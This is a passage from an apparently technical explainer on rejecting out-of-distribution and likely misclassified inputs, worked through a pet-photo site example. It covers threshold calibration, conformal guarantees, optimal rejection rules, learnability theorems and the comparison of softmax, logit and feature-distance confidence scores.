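Franc and colleagues go further and argue that a cap on all rejections isn't applicable when the OOD share keeps changing. A changing share is a problem for designing the best rule, because the share affects how much weight to give to signs that an input is OOD. It matters less for a site that already has a score and only needs a threshold, because the site can take the scores of recent photos, without knowing which were OOD, and find the value that 10% of them fall below. To design the rule itself, Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the ID share from unlabelled traffic and a set of inputs that are certainly ID.

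### Setting a threshold on held-out data

The usual way to set a threshold is to score a calibration set, a sample of inputs not used to train the classifier. Training inputs would be misleading because a network tends to be more confident on them. For a target coverage $c$, Pugnana and colleagues describe setting the threshold at the $(1-c) \times 100$th percentile of the calibration scores. To accept 95% of pets, the site could score 1,000 held-out pet photos and put the threshold just above the 50th lowest score.

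The calibration set has to match the limit:

- For a minimum share of ID inputs accepted, the site needs ID photos, but not their class labels.
- For a minimum share of correctly classified inputs accepted, it needs class labels too, so that it can remove the misclassified photos before finding the percentile. Xia and Bouganis note that this requires no OOD data.
- For a cap on all rejections, it needs a sample of real traffic, including whatever OOD photos people upload.

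Calibrating on the wrong set can cause the site to exceed its rejection budget. Suppose the site wants to reject 10% of all photos but calibrates on pets alone. The threshold will reject about 800 of the day's 8,000 pets. With the score in the example, a lower threshold already rejected 60% of OOD photos, so this one will reject at least 1,200 of them. The reviewers will get at least 2,000 photos instead of 1,000.

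A calibration set also gives only an estimate of the true percentile. With 1,000 photos and a 5% target, the true ID rejection rate typically falls within about 0.7 percentage points of the target. With 100 photos, it typically falls within about 2 points, which is about 160 photos in a set of 8,000 pet photos.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a guarantee that holds for a calibration set of any size. It doesn't require the score to be accurate or to follow a particular distribution. The main assumption is that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

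Suppose the site has 99 calibration photos of pets and one new pet photo arrives. If the 100 photos are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new photo's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. A rule that rejects the new photo only when its score is among the five lowest therefore has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, even if the score is useless.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply this method to language-model services. Their example is a shopping assistant that handles orders and returns, and should reject a request for medical advice before the model writes an answer. Their main score comes from a linear classifier that reads the model's internal features at one layer. For a target $\varepsilon$ and $M$ ID calibration inputs, they give the bound

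$$P(\text{reject a new ID input}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With a 5% target, the bound is 6% for 99 calibration inputs and 5.1% for 999.

The probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. On five text datasets, the SCOPE thresholds rejected between 1.1% and 8.6% of ID inputs, against a target of 5%. Sampling error in the calibration and test sets probably explains much of that spread.

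The guarantee covers all in-distribution inputs together, so rejection rates can differ between classes. A system could reject 2% of dogs and 15% of rabbits and still meet a 5% target. The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of the accepted answers.

A rejection budget also does not guarantee that the system will reject any OOD inputs. In one SCOPE test, the ID inputs were newsgroup posts and the OOD inputs came from a dataset for a different language task. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the ID features relative to their spread, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 84%. Yet at the calibrated threshold it rejected essentially none of the OOD inputs, which tended to score lower than ID inputs but not low enough to fall within the bottom 5% of ID scores. The linear classifier had a lower AUROC of 75% but rejected 40% of the OOD inputs.

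### What fails when traffic changes

The conformal guarantee holds when the OOD share changes, because it concerns only ID inputs. The total workload can still double, as in the example when the OOD share rises from 20% to 50%. The guarantee no longer applies if the ID inputs themselves change, because new ID inputs are then not exchangeable with the calibration set.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with 500 banking questions that a language model had reworded without changing the customer's intent, so the service should still have answered them. The table compares the rejection rate on these questions with the rate on held-out text from another dataset, where nothing had changed since calibration. The target rejection rate was 5% in both cases.

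| Score | Unchanged text rejected | Reworded questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 6% | 13% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 5% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 100% |

All three scores stayed close to the target on unchanged text, but Mahalanobis distance rejected every reworded question. The pet site could have a similar failure if a new version of its app compressed photos differently. If this affected a tenth of the 8,000 pet photos and the score rejected every affected photo, the site would reject those 800 photos plus about 360 of the other pet photos, which exceeds the whole budget before counting any OOD photos.

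These tests used stored data in shuffled order. Li, Wang and colleagues caution that real traffic may change over time, adapt to the system or depend on how an earlier step routes requests. For example, a user whose photo is rejected might crop it and upload it again until a version passes.

With a fixed threshold, at least some changes show up in the rejection rate. SCOPE includes a statistical test for a rise in that rate. The test tracks a value that starts at 1, increases after each rejection, decreases after each acceptance, and triggers an alarm when it reaches a set level. With a baseline rejection rate of 5% and the paper's default settings, each rejection multiplies the value by 6, each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74, and the alarm level is 100. If the true rejection rate never exceeds the baseline, the chance of an alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

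The pet site normally rejects 16% of its photos with the threshold in the example, so a test against a 5% baseline would eventually raise an alarm on an ordinary day. With a baseline slightly above 16%, an alarm would indicate a change from normal traffic, but the operators would still have to look at some rejected photos to find out whether more cars had arrived or the pet photos had changed.

### A fixed threshold or the lowest scores in each batch

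The site could reject the 1,000 lowest-scoring photos in each day's 10,000 instead of using a fixed threshold. This meets the cap exactly, whatever people upload, and needs no calibration set. It also uses all the available review time. On a day when people upload only pet photos, the fixed threshold that rejects 5% of them would send reviewers 500 photos, although they could check 1,000.

The disadvantage appears on a day with many OOD photos. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 photos are OOD and another 1,000 are misclassified pets, for a total of 6,000 bad photos. Rejecting the 1,000 lowest-scoring photos leaves at least 5,000 bad photos among the 9,000 accepted, so the selective risk is at least 55.6%, even with a perfect ranking. The fixed threshold rejects 250 pets and 3,000 OOD photos. Its selective risk is between 40.7% and 44.4%, depending on how many of those 250 pets were misclassified.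 The threshold does better, even with an imperfect score, because it rejects more than three times as many photos.

Ranking within a batch also makes each decision depend on the other photos. The site might accept a blurry photo of a cat on a day with many cars and reject the same photo the next day. It has to wait for the batch to fill, so the method doesn't work for systems that must respond immediately. Smaller batches shorten the wait but use the budget less efficiently. If the site rejects one photo from each batch of ten, it can reject only one even when six are bad, and it must still reject one when none are.

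Published risk-coverage curves usually assume that the system hits each coverage level exactly. Narasimhan and colleagues, for example, tune each method's threshold or cost setting to reach a given rejection rate. Ranking inputs within a large batch comes close to exact coverage. But a threshold chosen last month may give a different coverage today, and the curve doesn't show by how much.

As a compromise, the site can use a rolling threshold, recomputing the 10th percentile from the last few thousand scores and applying it to the next photo. This avoids waiting and keeps the workload near the cap, but after a sudden change the workload will exceed the cap until the new photos make up enough of the sample.

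The site could also separate rejecting a photo from reviewing it. It would use a fixed threshold to decide which photos not to label automatically, and reviewers would check as many of those as they have time for. On the day when half the photos are OOD, reviewers would check 1,000 of the 3,250 rejected photos and the other 2,250 would stay unlabelled. This works only if a missing label does less harm than a wrong one. The site would also need to limit both reviews and missing labels.

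## The best possible rejection rule

Whatever its rejection limit, the pet site must decide which inputs to reject first. The best order depends on probabilities that no real site knows exactly, but deriving it shows what a confidence score has to estimate.

### Ranking photos by their chance of being bad

Under a cap on all rejections, the best rule uses three quantities:

- $r$, the probability that the classifier gets the photo wrong if the photo is ID
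- $g$, the density ratio, which is how likely the photo is under the OOD distribution divided by how likely it is under the ID distribution
- $p$, the ID share, which is 0.8 on the pet site

The first two differ from photo to photo, and $p$ is the same for all of them. Let $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of photo $x$ under the two distributions. Photos like $x$ arrive from the ID distribution at a rate proportional to $p\,P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and from the OOD distribution at a rate proportional to $(1-p)\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$. A share $r$ of the ID ones are bad, and so are all of the OOD ones. The probability that the photo is bad is therefore

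$$b = \frac{p\,P_{\text{in}}(x)\,r + (1-p)\,P_{\text{out}}(x)}{p\,P_{\text{in}}(x) + (1-p)\,P_{\text{out}}(x)} = \frac{p\,r + (1-p)\,g}{p + (1-p)\,g}$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$.

If every accepted bad photo does the same harm, the site should reject the photos with the highest $b$ until it has used its whole budget. The expected number of bad photos among those rejected is the sum of their $b$ values, and for a fixed number of rejections, choosing the highest values makes that sum largest. Using the whole budget can't raise the selective risk, because each photo the site rejects next is at least as likely to be bad as the average photo still accepted.

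Of three photos with $p = 0.8$, the first might show a long-haired animal that could be a cat or a rabbit, the second a fox that the classifier confidently labels "dog", and the third an ordinary cat.

| Photo | $r$ | $g$ | Chance it is OOD | Chance it is bad ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.51 |
| Confident but strange | 0.05 | 5 | 56% | 0.58 |
| Clear | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.07 |

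For the ambiguous photo, the calculation is $(0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1) = 0.42 / 0.82 = 0.51$. With one rejection available, the site should reject the strange photo, and with two it should also reject the ambiguous one.

Neither MSP nor the density ratio can produce this order. Even if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, MSP would be 0.95 for both the strange photo and the clear one, although the strange photo is about eight times as likely to be bad. The density ratio is 0.1 for both the ambiguous photo and the clear one, although the ambiguous photo is seven times as likely to be bad.

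The ideal order is the same for every budget, so a site that doubles its budget keeps all its earlier rejections and adds the next photos on the list. But the order depends on the mix of inputs. If only 10% of photos were OOD, the strange photo's chance of being bad would fall to 0.39 while the ambiguous photo's stayed at 0.51, so the ambiguous photo would move ahead of the strange one.

### Why the boundary changes slope with the budget

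Each photo can be drawn as a point on a graph with $r$ on one axis and $g$ on the other. Suppose the budget allows the site to reject every photo whose chance of being bad is above a cutoff $\lambda$. Multiplying $b > \lambda$ through by the denominator and collecting terms gives

$$r + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(1-\lambda)\,g > \lambda$$

The boundary between accepted and rejected photos is therefore a straight line, but the weight on $g$ depends on the cutoff $\lambda$. At $p = 0.8$ the weight is $0.25 \times (1 - \lambda)$, which is 0.125 for a small budget with a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.225 for a larger budget with a cutoff of 0.1.

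The weight shrinks at high cutoffs because each photo counts as bad at most once. A higher $g$ means the photo is more likely to be OOD, and every OOD photo is bad. This adds a lot to the risk if the photo would otherwise be fine, but little if the classifier would probably get it wrong anyway.

The lines have different slopes and all cross at the same point, where $r = 1$ and $g = -p/(1-p)$, or $-4$ on the pet site. A density ratio can't be negative, so no photo lies at or beyond that point. The lines therefore never meet where photos can lie, and each larger budget's rejection region contains all the smaller ones. This is why one order works for every budget.

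A score that adds $r$ to a fixed multiple of $g$ has parallel boundaries, so it can match the ideal order at one budget and get it wrong at another. For example, a weight of 0.125 on $g$ is right for a cutoff of 0.5, but it can misorder two photos well below that cutoff. If one has $r = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$, and the other has $r = 0.02$ and $g = 1.2$, their chances of being bad are 0.22 and 0.25, so the second should be rejected first. The fixed-weight score gives them 0.21 and 0.17, so it rejects the first photo before the second.

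The weight on $g$ changes again when the two kinds of error have unequal costs. If an accepted OOD photo costs $k$ times as much as a misclassified pet, the site should rank photos by expected cost, and the factor $(1 - \lambda)$ becomes $(k - \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is now a cutoff on that cost. The weight is negative when $k$ is below the cutoff. Suppose the labels only suggest search tags, so that $k = 0.3$, and the cutoff is 0.4. A photo with $r = 0.45$ and $g = 0.1$ should go to a reviewer, but one with the same $r$ and $g = 5$ should not, because it is probably OOD and accepting it would do little harm.

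### The published results

Narasimhan and colleagues derive their rule from a version of the problem with penalties instead of a cap. The total penalty is a weighted sum of three rates: the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies, with weight $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$; the share of ID inputs it rejects, with weight $c_{\text{in}}$; and the share of OOD inputs it accepts, with weight $c_{\text{out}}$. For a single input, rejecting contributes $c_{\text{in}} P_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the total, while accepting contributes $(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(x)\,r + c_{\text{out}} P_{\text{out}}(x)$. The best rule chooses whichever is smaller, so it rejects when

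$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,r + c_{\text{out}}\,g > c_{\text{in}}$$

This is their Lemma 3.1. By the same lemma, the system should also reject any input that cannot come from the ID distribution and give each accepted input its most probable label.

The Lagrange multiplier is the penalty per rejection at which the rule uses exactly the budget. If the weights in the objective make every accepted bad input count the same, the rule is the line in the previous subsection, and the penalty is the cutoff $\lambda$. A site with few reviewers should use a large penalty and reject only photos that are very likely to be bad.

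The proof assumes that the densities and class probabilities vary continuously, so that every budget has a matching penalty per rejection. If many photos have exactly the same score, there may be no such penalty. Franc and colleagues (2024) handle ties by randomly choosing whether to reject each tied input. If 1,000 photos tie at the cutoff and the site has 400 rejections left, it can reject each of them with probability 0.4.

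Franc and colleagues (2023) prove that a score of the form $r + \mu g$, with some constant $\mu$, is optimal in three versions of the problem. The first sets a penalty for each outcome. The second limits the shares of ID and OOD inputs accepted. The third replaces the limit on OOD inputs with a minimum for the share of accepted inputs that are ID. The constant differs between versions and usually has no simple formula, but it has one in the first version. If every rejection has a penalty of $\lambda$ and every accepted bad input a penalty of 1, that formula again gives the same line as the cap.

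In that paper's test on synthetic data, no threshold on $r$ alone could meet both limits. With $g$ alone, 15.7% of the accepted ID inputs were misclassified, and the best combination of $r$ and $g$ reduced this to 13.3%. The gain is modest in this example, and a real system would also have errors in its estimates of $r$ and $g$.

### When the limit is on ID inputs

The 2024 paper has a different limit. The system must accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs, and it minimises

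$$(1-a) \times \text{selective risk on ID inputs} + a \times \text{share of OOD inputs accepted}$$

where $a$ is the weight on OOD errors. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule rejects the inputs with the highest values of

$$r + \frac{a\,t}{1-a}\,g$$

The weight on $g$ depends on the limit $t$ because selective risk divides the number of misclassified ID inputs accepted by the number of all ID inputs accepted, which changes with $t$. The OOD term always divides by the total number of OOD inputs. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the site has 8,000 pet photos and 2,000 OOD photos. If it accepts 95% of the pet photos, each misclassified one it accepts adds 1/7,600 to the selective risk. If it accepts half of them, each adds 1/4,000. An accepted OOD photo adds 1/2,000 to the other term in both cases, so it counts as much as 3.8 misclassified pet photos under the first limit and 2 under the second.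 The weight on $g$ therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

The best rule can always accept exactly the minimum share of ID inputs, as the argument requires. If a rule accepted more, the site could reject some of the accepted photos at random, which would leave the selective risk unchanged and wouldn't let in any more OOD photos. If the objective instead counted misclassified ID inputs as a share of all ID inputs, $t$ would drop out and the weight would be $a/(1-a)$.

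Under a cap on all rejections, the weight also depends on the limit, but for another reason. Rejecting an OOD photo uses up some of that cap but doesn't count toward a limit on rejected ID inputs, so strange photos should be rejected earlier under the ID limit. Suppose the ambiguous photo were a little worse, with $r = 0.6$. Its chance of being bad would be 0.61, above the strange photo's 0.58, so a site with a cap on all rejections should reject it first. With $a = 0.2$ and $t = 0.95$, the score of Franc and colleagues is 0.62 for the ambiguous photo and 1.24 for the strange one, so a site that must accept 95% of pets should reject the strange one first. The ambiguous photo is almost certainly a pet, so rejecting it would use some of the allowance for rejected pets, while rejecting the strange one has a 56% chance of using none.

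No single order is best for joint rejection, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions. Two sites with the same classifier and photos should rank the photos differently if one limits its reviewers' workload and the other limits how many pet photos it holds back.

### Chow's rule and the density ratio as special cases

If no OOD inputs ever arrive, $p = 1$ and the chance of being bad is just $r$. The rule then becomes Chow's rule, which rejects inputs whose top class probability is too low. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) stresses that when all errors cost the same, the best score in this setting is the probability of error rather than a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, such as entropy. The two scores can rank inputs differently. A photo with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit has a 50% chance of error, and one with 0.6,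 0.2 and 0.2 has a 40% chance. The second has higher entropy, so a rule based on entropy would reject the less risky photo first.

At the other extreme, suppose the classifier never misclassifies an ID input. Then $r$ is zero everywhere, and the chance of being bad depends only on $g$ and rises with it. Ranking inputs by $g$ is also right if the classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every ID input, because $r$ is then the same for all inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues get the density-ratio rule by setting $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, which removes misclassified ID inputs from the objective. For pure OOD detection, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no score rejects more OOD inputs than the density ratio does for the same share of ID inputs rejected.

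Franc and colleagues conclude that all existing OOD detection methods with a single score are suboptimal for joint rejection. This is true of a score that reflects only $r$ or only $g$, unless $r$ and $g$ rank the inputs the same way. But a single score can be optimal, because $b$ is itself one number.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) avoids the division into $r$ and $g$. It compares the distribution of inputs the classifier gets right with the distribution of inputs it gets wrong, whatever the reason for the mistake. Ranking by the ratio of the "wrong" density to the "right" density gives the same order as $b$, since the odds $b/(1-b)$ equal that ratio times a constant. Nobody has to decide whether a blurred dog photo is ID. However, the "wrong" distribution is harder to learn about piece by piece. The site can estimate $r$ from labelled pet photos alone, but the pooled distribution also includes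 every kind of OOD photo.

Combining the two quantities also makes their scale important. Under Chow's rule, an overconfident classifier does no harm if it still ranks the inputs correctly, because the site can move the threshold. Joint rejection adds $r$ to a multiple of $g$. If the classifier understates $r$ for every photo, the sum gives too much weight to $g$, and the site will reject too many strange photos and too few ambiguous ones.

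### How MSP can miss an unknown class

Narasimhan and colleagues show that MSP can fail badly even in the open-set setting, where the OOD inputs belong to one more class of the same general kind, such as hamsters on the pet site.

Suppose four kinds of animal appear in the uploaded photos, but the training data has no hamsters. Take two photos and the true probability of each animal given the photo:

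| Photo | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Hamster | MSP | Chance "cat" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0.90 | 10% |
| B | 9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.90 | 91% |

A classifier trained on three classes can at best learn the probability of each class given that the animal is not a hamster. For photo B, dividing 9%, 0.5% and 0.5% by their total of 10% gives 90%, 5% and 5%, the same as for photo A. This discards the probability that the animal is a hamster, so no threshold on MSP can separate the two photos, even though the classifier has learned the three-class problem perfectly.

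Narasimhan and colleagues give an example with ten classes, one of them unknown, and an input for which the nine known classes are equally likely. MSP is then 1/9 whether the unknown class has a probability of 1% or 99%. A threshold above 1/9 therefore rejects all such inputs, and a threshold below it accepts them all. They prove that for any threshold, there is a set of class probabilities for which MSP makes the wrong decision.

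They also show that the ideal rule can be written as rejecting an input when its MSP is *higher* than a threshold, which they call the exact opposite of the usual rule. The threshold varies by input, in proportion to the true probability of the most likely known class. For photo B that probability is only 9%, so an MSP of 0.90 is ten times too high and reveals the missing hamster. This doesn't mean that a high MSP generally indicates an OOD input, and the rule can't be used directly, because anyone who knew the true 9% would already know about the hamster.

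A second example shows how confidence can grow as inputs get stranger. Narasimhan and colleagues draw two classes as overlapping bell curves on a line, with OOD inputs spread evenly along it. Suppose the curves are centred at $-1$ and $1$ with a standard deviation of 1, the OOD inputs range from $-5$ to $5$, and 80% of inputs are ID. Then:

| Position | MSP | $g$ | Chance of being bad |
|---|---|---|---|
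| 0, halfway between the classes | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 1, the centre of one class | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 4, far out on one side | 0.9997 | 45 | 0.92 |

At position 4, one class is thousands of times more likely than the other, so the classifier gives it a probability close to 1. But both classes are very rare there, and nearly all inputs there are OOD. MSP would accept this input before any of the others.

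Narasimhan and colleagues add that the highest logit and the gap between the top two probabilities can fail in the same way, since neither contains information about the OOD distribution. These examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. In tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel, MSP separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones far better than chance. MSP works to the extent that the classifier assigns low confidence to unfamiliar inputs. This depends on the particular network and data, and the theory doesn't guarantee it.

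### Why ID data alone isn't enough

A site can learn $r$ from labelled pet photos, but not $g$, because $g$ is a ratio that includes the density of OOD photos. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can learn joint rejection from ID data alone.

Suppose half of all pet photos are taken indoors and half outdoors, the classifier is equally accurate on both, and the site must accept at least half of the pet photos. In one world, every OOD photo looks just like an outdoor pet photo. The best rule is then to reject all outdoor photos, which lets in no OOD photos. In another world, every OOD photo looks just like an indoor pet photo, and the best rule is to reject all indoor photos. The training photos are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only those photos must produce the same rule in both. Whatever that rule is, it will let in at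 least half of the OOD photos in one of the two worlds, and training on more pet photos wouldn't change this.

The theorem uses a strict definition of learning, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For any desired accuracy, some number of training examples must be enough for the method to get that close to the best possible rule with high probability. The same number must work for every ID distribution, every OOD distribution and every OOD share. Franc and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the method has at least two rejection rules to choose from. Their proof shows that any method that could PAC learn joint rejection could also PAC learn OOD detection, which earlier work had proved impossible.

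Fang, Li and colleagues give an extended account of that earlier work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). One cause of the difficulty is that some inputs could be either ID or OOD, and the best decision on them depends on the OOD share. A site should accept them if OOD photos are rare and reject them if OOD photos are common, but it can't tell which is the case from ID data. They also prove that, even without such overlap, learning is impossible for models of limited complexity when there are infinitely many possible inputs. They conclude that nobody should expect one OOD detection algorithm to work everywhere.

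Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which learning is possible. One set requires finitely many possible inputs, no overlap between ID and OOD inputs, and a flexible enough model. They take this as support for detecting far-OOD images. Digital images meet the first requirement because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee based on it could require an impractical amount of training data.

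Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, offer a more useful explanation of why detectors trained only on ID data often work. They first confirm that assuming only that ID and OOD inputs don't overlap isn't enough to guarantee a detection error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the OOD share. On the pet site that bound is 16%, hardly better than the 20% error rate from accepting everything.

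Suppose instead that there is a gap between the two kinds of input, so that every OOD input is more than some known distance from every possible ID input. A method can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a similar result without a gap if the ID density or the OOD density changes smoothly enough, because then few inputs of one kind can lie close to the other. In both cases, the amount of data needed may depend on the ID distribution. A single amount is enough for every ID distribution only if the ID inputs are confined to a region of known size.

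Nearest-neighbour scores roughly amount to accepting inputs that lie near a training example, usually with distances measured between a network's features instead of between raw images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the standard benchmarks have helpful properties of this sort. They leave open how much this explains the results of particular methods. A wide gap may well separate photos of cars from all pet photos, but photos of foxes may lie closer to some of them.

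Another option is to guess $P_{\text{out}}(x)$, the missing half of $g$. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over all possible inputs, $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ would be constant, and $g$ would rank inputs by how rare they are in the ID distribution. A site can estimate that rarity from pet photos alone. But the guess depends on how the inputs are represented, because a distribution that is even over pixel values is generally not even over a network's features. Two scores that both reject "rare" photos can therefore assume different OOD distributions.

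The guess doesn't have to be very accurate. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a rule built from estimates comes close to the best possible penalty when the average errors in the class probabilities and in $1/(1+g)$ are small. Large mistakes about very strange inputs barely change $1/(1+g)$. If the true density ratio is 500 and the estimate is 50, the error in $1/(1+g)$ is less than 0.02, and the site will probably reject the photo either way. Mistakes near the boundary do more harm. If a fox photo has a true ratio of 5 but an estimate of 0.1, the rule would treat it just like the clear photo of a cat.

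The theorem applies only to methods that use nothing but ID data. A running site also has the photos its users have uploaded. Nobody has marked which of these are OOD, but comparing them with known pet photos gives information about $g$. Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both build practical methods that use such unlabelled photos.

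## What each score measures and which errors it finds

The ideal rule needs two quantities for each photo: $r$, the chance of a wrong label if the photo is ID, and $g$, the density ratio. Common confidence scores are proxies for one or both, computed from numbers the classifier already produces. A ResNet-50 trained on 200 classes turns a photo into 2,048 features, then 200 logits, then 200 probabilities, losing information along the way. The probabilities describe the choice between classes, so scores based on them should mainly track $r$. The features also contain information that doesn't affect that choice, and some of it can reveal that a photo is unusual, which is closer to what $g$ measures.

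As before, a higher score means more reason to accept, though some papers define the same scores with the opposite sign.

### Softmax scores

The two main softmax scores are MSP, the highest $p_i$, and negative entropy:

$$\text{negative entropy} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. MSP uses only the top probability, so it gives the same score to a photo with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An entropy rule rejects the second photo first.

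Both scores should find ID photos near the boundary between two classes, where most misclassifications happen. They should also find OOD photos when the classifier divides its probability among several classes. Entropy may have a small advantage on these OOD photos, because probability spread over dozens of classes suggests that none of them fits. Neither score can find a misclassified or OOD photo when the classifier gives one class much more probability than the others, such as a rabbit that looks just like a cat or a fox that it labels "dog".

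### Logit scores

Maximum logit, $\max_i z_i$, and energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, both skip the softmax step. They can order photos quite differently from MSP. Here are three photos with logits for cat, dog and rabbit:

| Photo | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 10 | 10.3 |
| B | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 1, 0, −9 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.3 |

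MSP rejects photo A before photo B, and energy does the reverse. Photo A might be a sharp picture of an animal with both cat-like and dog-like features. Photo B might be a car with a vaguely cat-like outline, which gives weak evidence for "cat" and none for the other classes. If so, MSP correctly ranks the photos by the risk of confusing two known classes, and energy correctly ranks them by unfamiliarity.

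Photo C has the same logits as A, minus 9 each. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$. This factor cancels in softmax, so A and C have identical probabilities. The logarithm in the energy score turns it into an added $c$, so the energies of A and C differ by 9.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends on the gaps between logits, but it barely changes once those gaps are large. Doubling the logits 8, 0 and 0 to 16, 0 and 0 doubles the energy but raises MSP only from 0.9993 to 0.9999998. Energy can therefore distinguish between confident predictions that have nearly identical MSPs.

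The overall level of the logits can be informative because each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so a photo that produces weak features tends to get small logits. But the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain that level. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would leave the probabilities and the loss unchanged but could reorder the energy scores. The energy score works when the level of the logits happens to differ between ID and OOD inputs, which the loss doesn't guarantee.

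Energy also has a weakness at finding ID errors, which follows from the formulas:

$$\text{energy} = \text{maximum logit} - \log(\text{MSP})$$

Among photos with the same top logit, the one with the lowest MSP has the highest energy. So the photo of a cat and a dog in the earlier example, with logits of 4, 4 and 0, had a higher energy than one with logits of 4, 0 and 0, although their maximum logits were equal. Energy and maximum logit can still find many errors, because misclassified photos often have a lower top logit than correctly classified ones.

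### Feature-distance scores

A feature-distance score compares a photo's features with those of the training photos. Let $h$ be the list of features, usually from the last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis score is

$$-\min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training data. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how training features spread around their own class average, and all classes share it. The score measures the distance to each class average, takes the smallest and reverses the sign. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes the result as a set of ellipsoids around the class averages, with every point on an ellipsoid at the same distance.

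Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for more in directions where training features vary little. Suppose features within a class have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A step of length 1 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. The score can therefore detect small departures from patterns that nearly all training photos share, but it is also sensitive to errors in estimating the smallest variances.

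A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more distribution to all the training features and subtracts the distance to that distribution's centre from each class distance. This reduces the effect of features that are unusual for every class. It was designed for near-OOD inputs.

The nearest-neighbour score is the negative distance from $h$ to its $k$-th closest training feature:

$$-\,\|h - h_{(k)}\|$$

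Researchers usually scale all the feature vectors to length 1 first. The score doesn't require a class to have a particular shape, so it can work for a class with several separate clusters, such as cats photographed indoors and cats photographed at night. However, the site has to store the training features and search them for each new photo.

Both distances should find OOD photos whose features lie far from all the training data. They are less suited to finding ID errors. A photo halfway between the cat and rabbit clusters may be far from both averages, so Mahalanobis distance could flag it. But if the training data contains many such photos, its nearest neighbours will be close and the nearest-neighbour score won't flag it. A rabbit whose features lie in the middle of the cat cluster has a small distance under both methods.

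The Mahalanobis score also ignores how close the other classes are, because it uses only the distance to the nearest class average. A photo at distances of 5, 6 and 50 from three class averages gets the same score as one at 5, 50 and 50. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) recovers some of this information by adding a multiple of the variance of the distances across classes. ID photos tend to be close to one class average and about equally far from the rest, which gives a high variance. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, this raised the AUROC for OOD detection from 87.8% to 88.6%. The variance alone reached only 59.9%, so it is useful mainly as a correction to the Mahalanobis score.

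### Scores from feature size and unused directions

Some scores use the features without comparing them with any class. The feature norm adds up their absolute values:

$$\|h\|_1 = |h_1| + |h_2| + \dots$$

It rests on the observation that familiar images often produce stronger features than unfamiliar ones.

Residual measures how much of a feature vector $h$ lies in directions in which the training features vary little. The method finds the directions in which they vary most (1,000 of the 2,048 for a ResNet-50), removes the part of $h$ that lies along them, and takes the negative length of what remains, $-\|h_\perp\|_2$. If training features varied in only the first two of three directions, a photo with features 3, 2 and 0.1 would score −0.1, and one with 3, 2 and 4 would score −4.

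ViM and GradNorm combine these quantities with the classifier's output:

$$\text{ViM} = \text{energy} - c\,\|h_\perp\|_2, \qquad \text{GradNorm} = \|h\|_1 \times \sum_i \left|p_i - \tfrac{1}{K}\right|$$

In ViM, the constant $c$ is the average maximum logit on ID data divided by the average length of $h_\perp$, which puts the two terms on a similar scale. GradNorm is named after the gradient size used in its original derivation, but Xia and Bouganis point out that it is a product of two scores. The second measures how far the probabilities are from being equal across all classes.

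Feature norm and Residual are unlikely to find ID errors. A misclassified rabbit has fur, ears and whiskers like those in the training photos, so its features can be large and point in the usual directions. GradNorm seems better suited because it includes the probabilities, but its second factor changes little when the probability is split between two classes. With 200 classes, this factor is 1.99 when one class has all the probability and 1.98 when two classes have half each. An even split between cat and dog therefore lowers the score by only about half a percent, which a modest increase in feature size easily outweighs.

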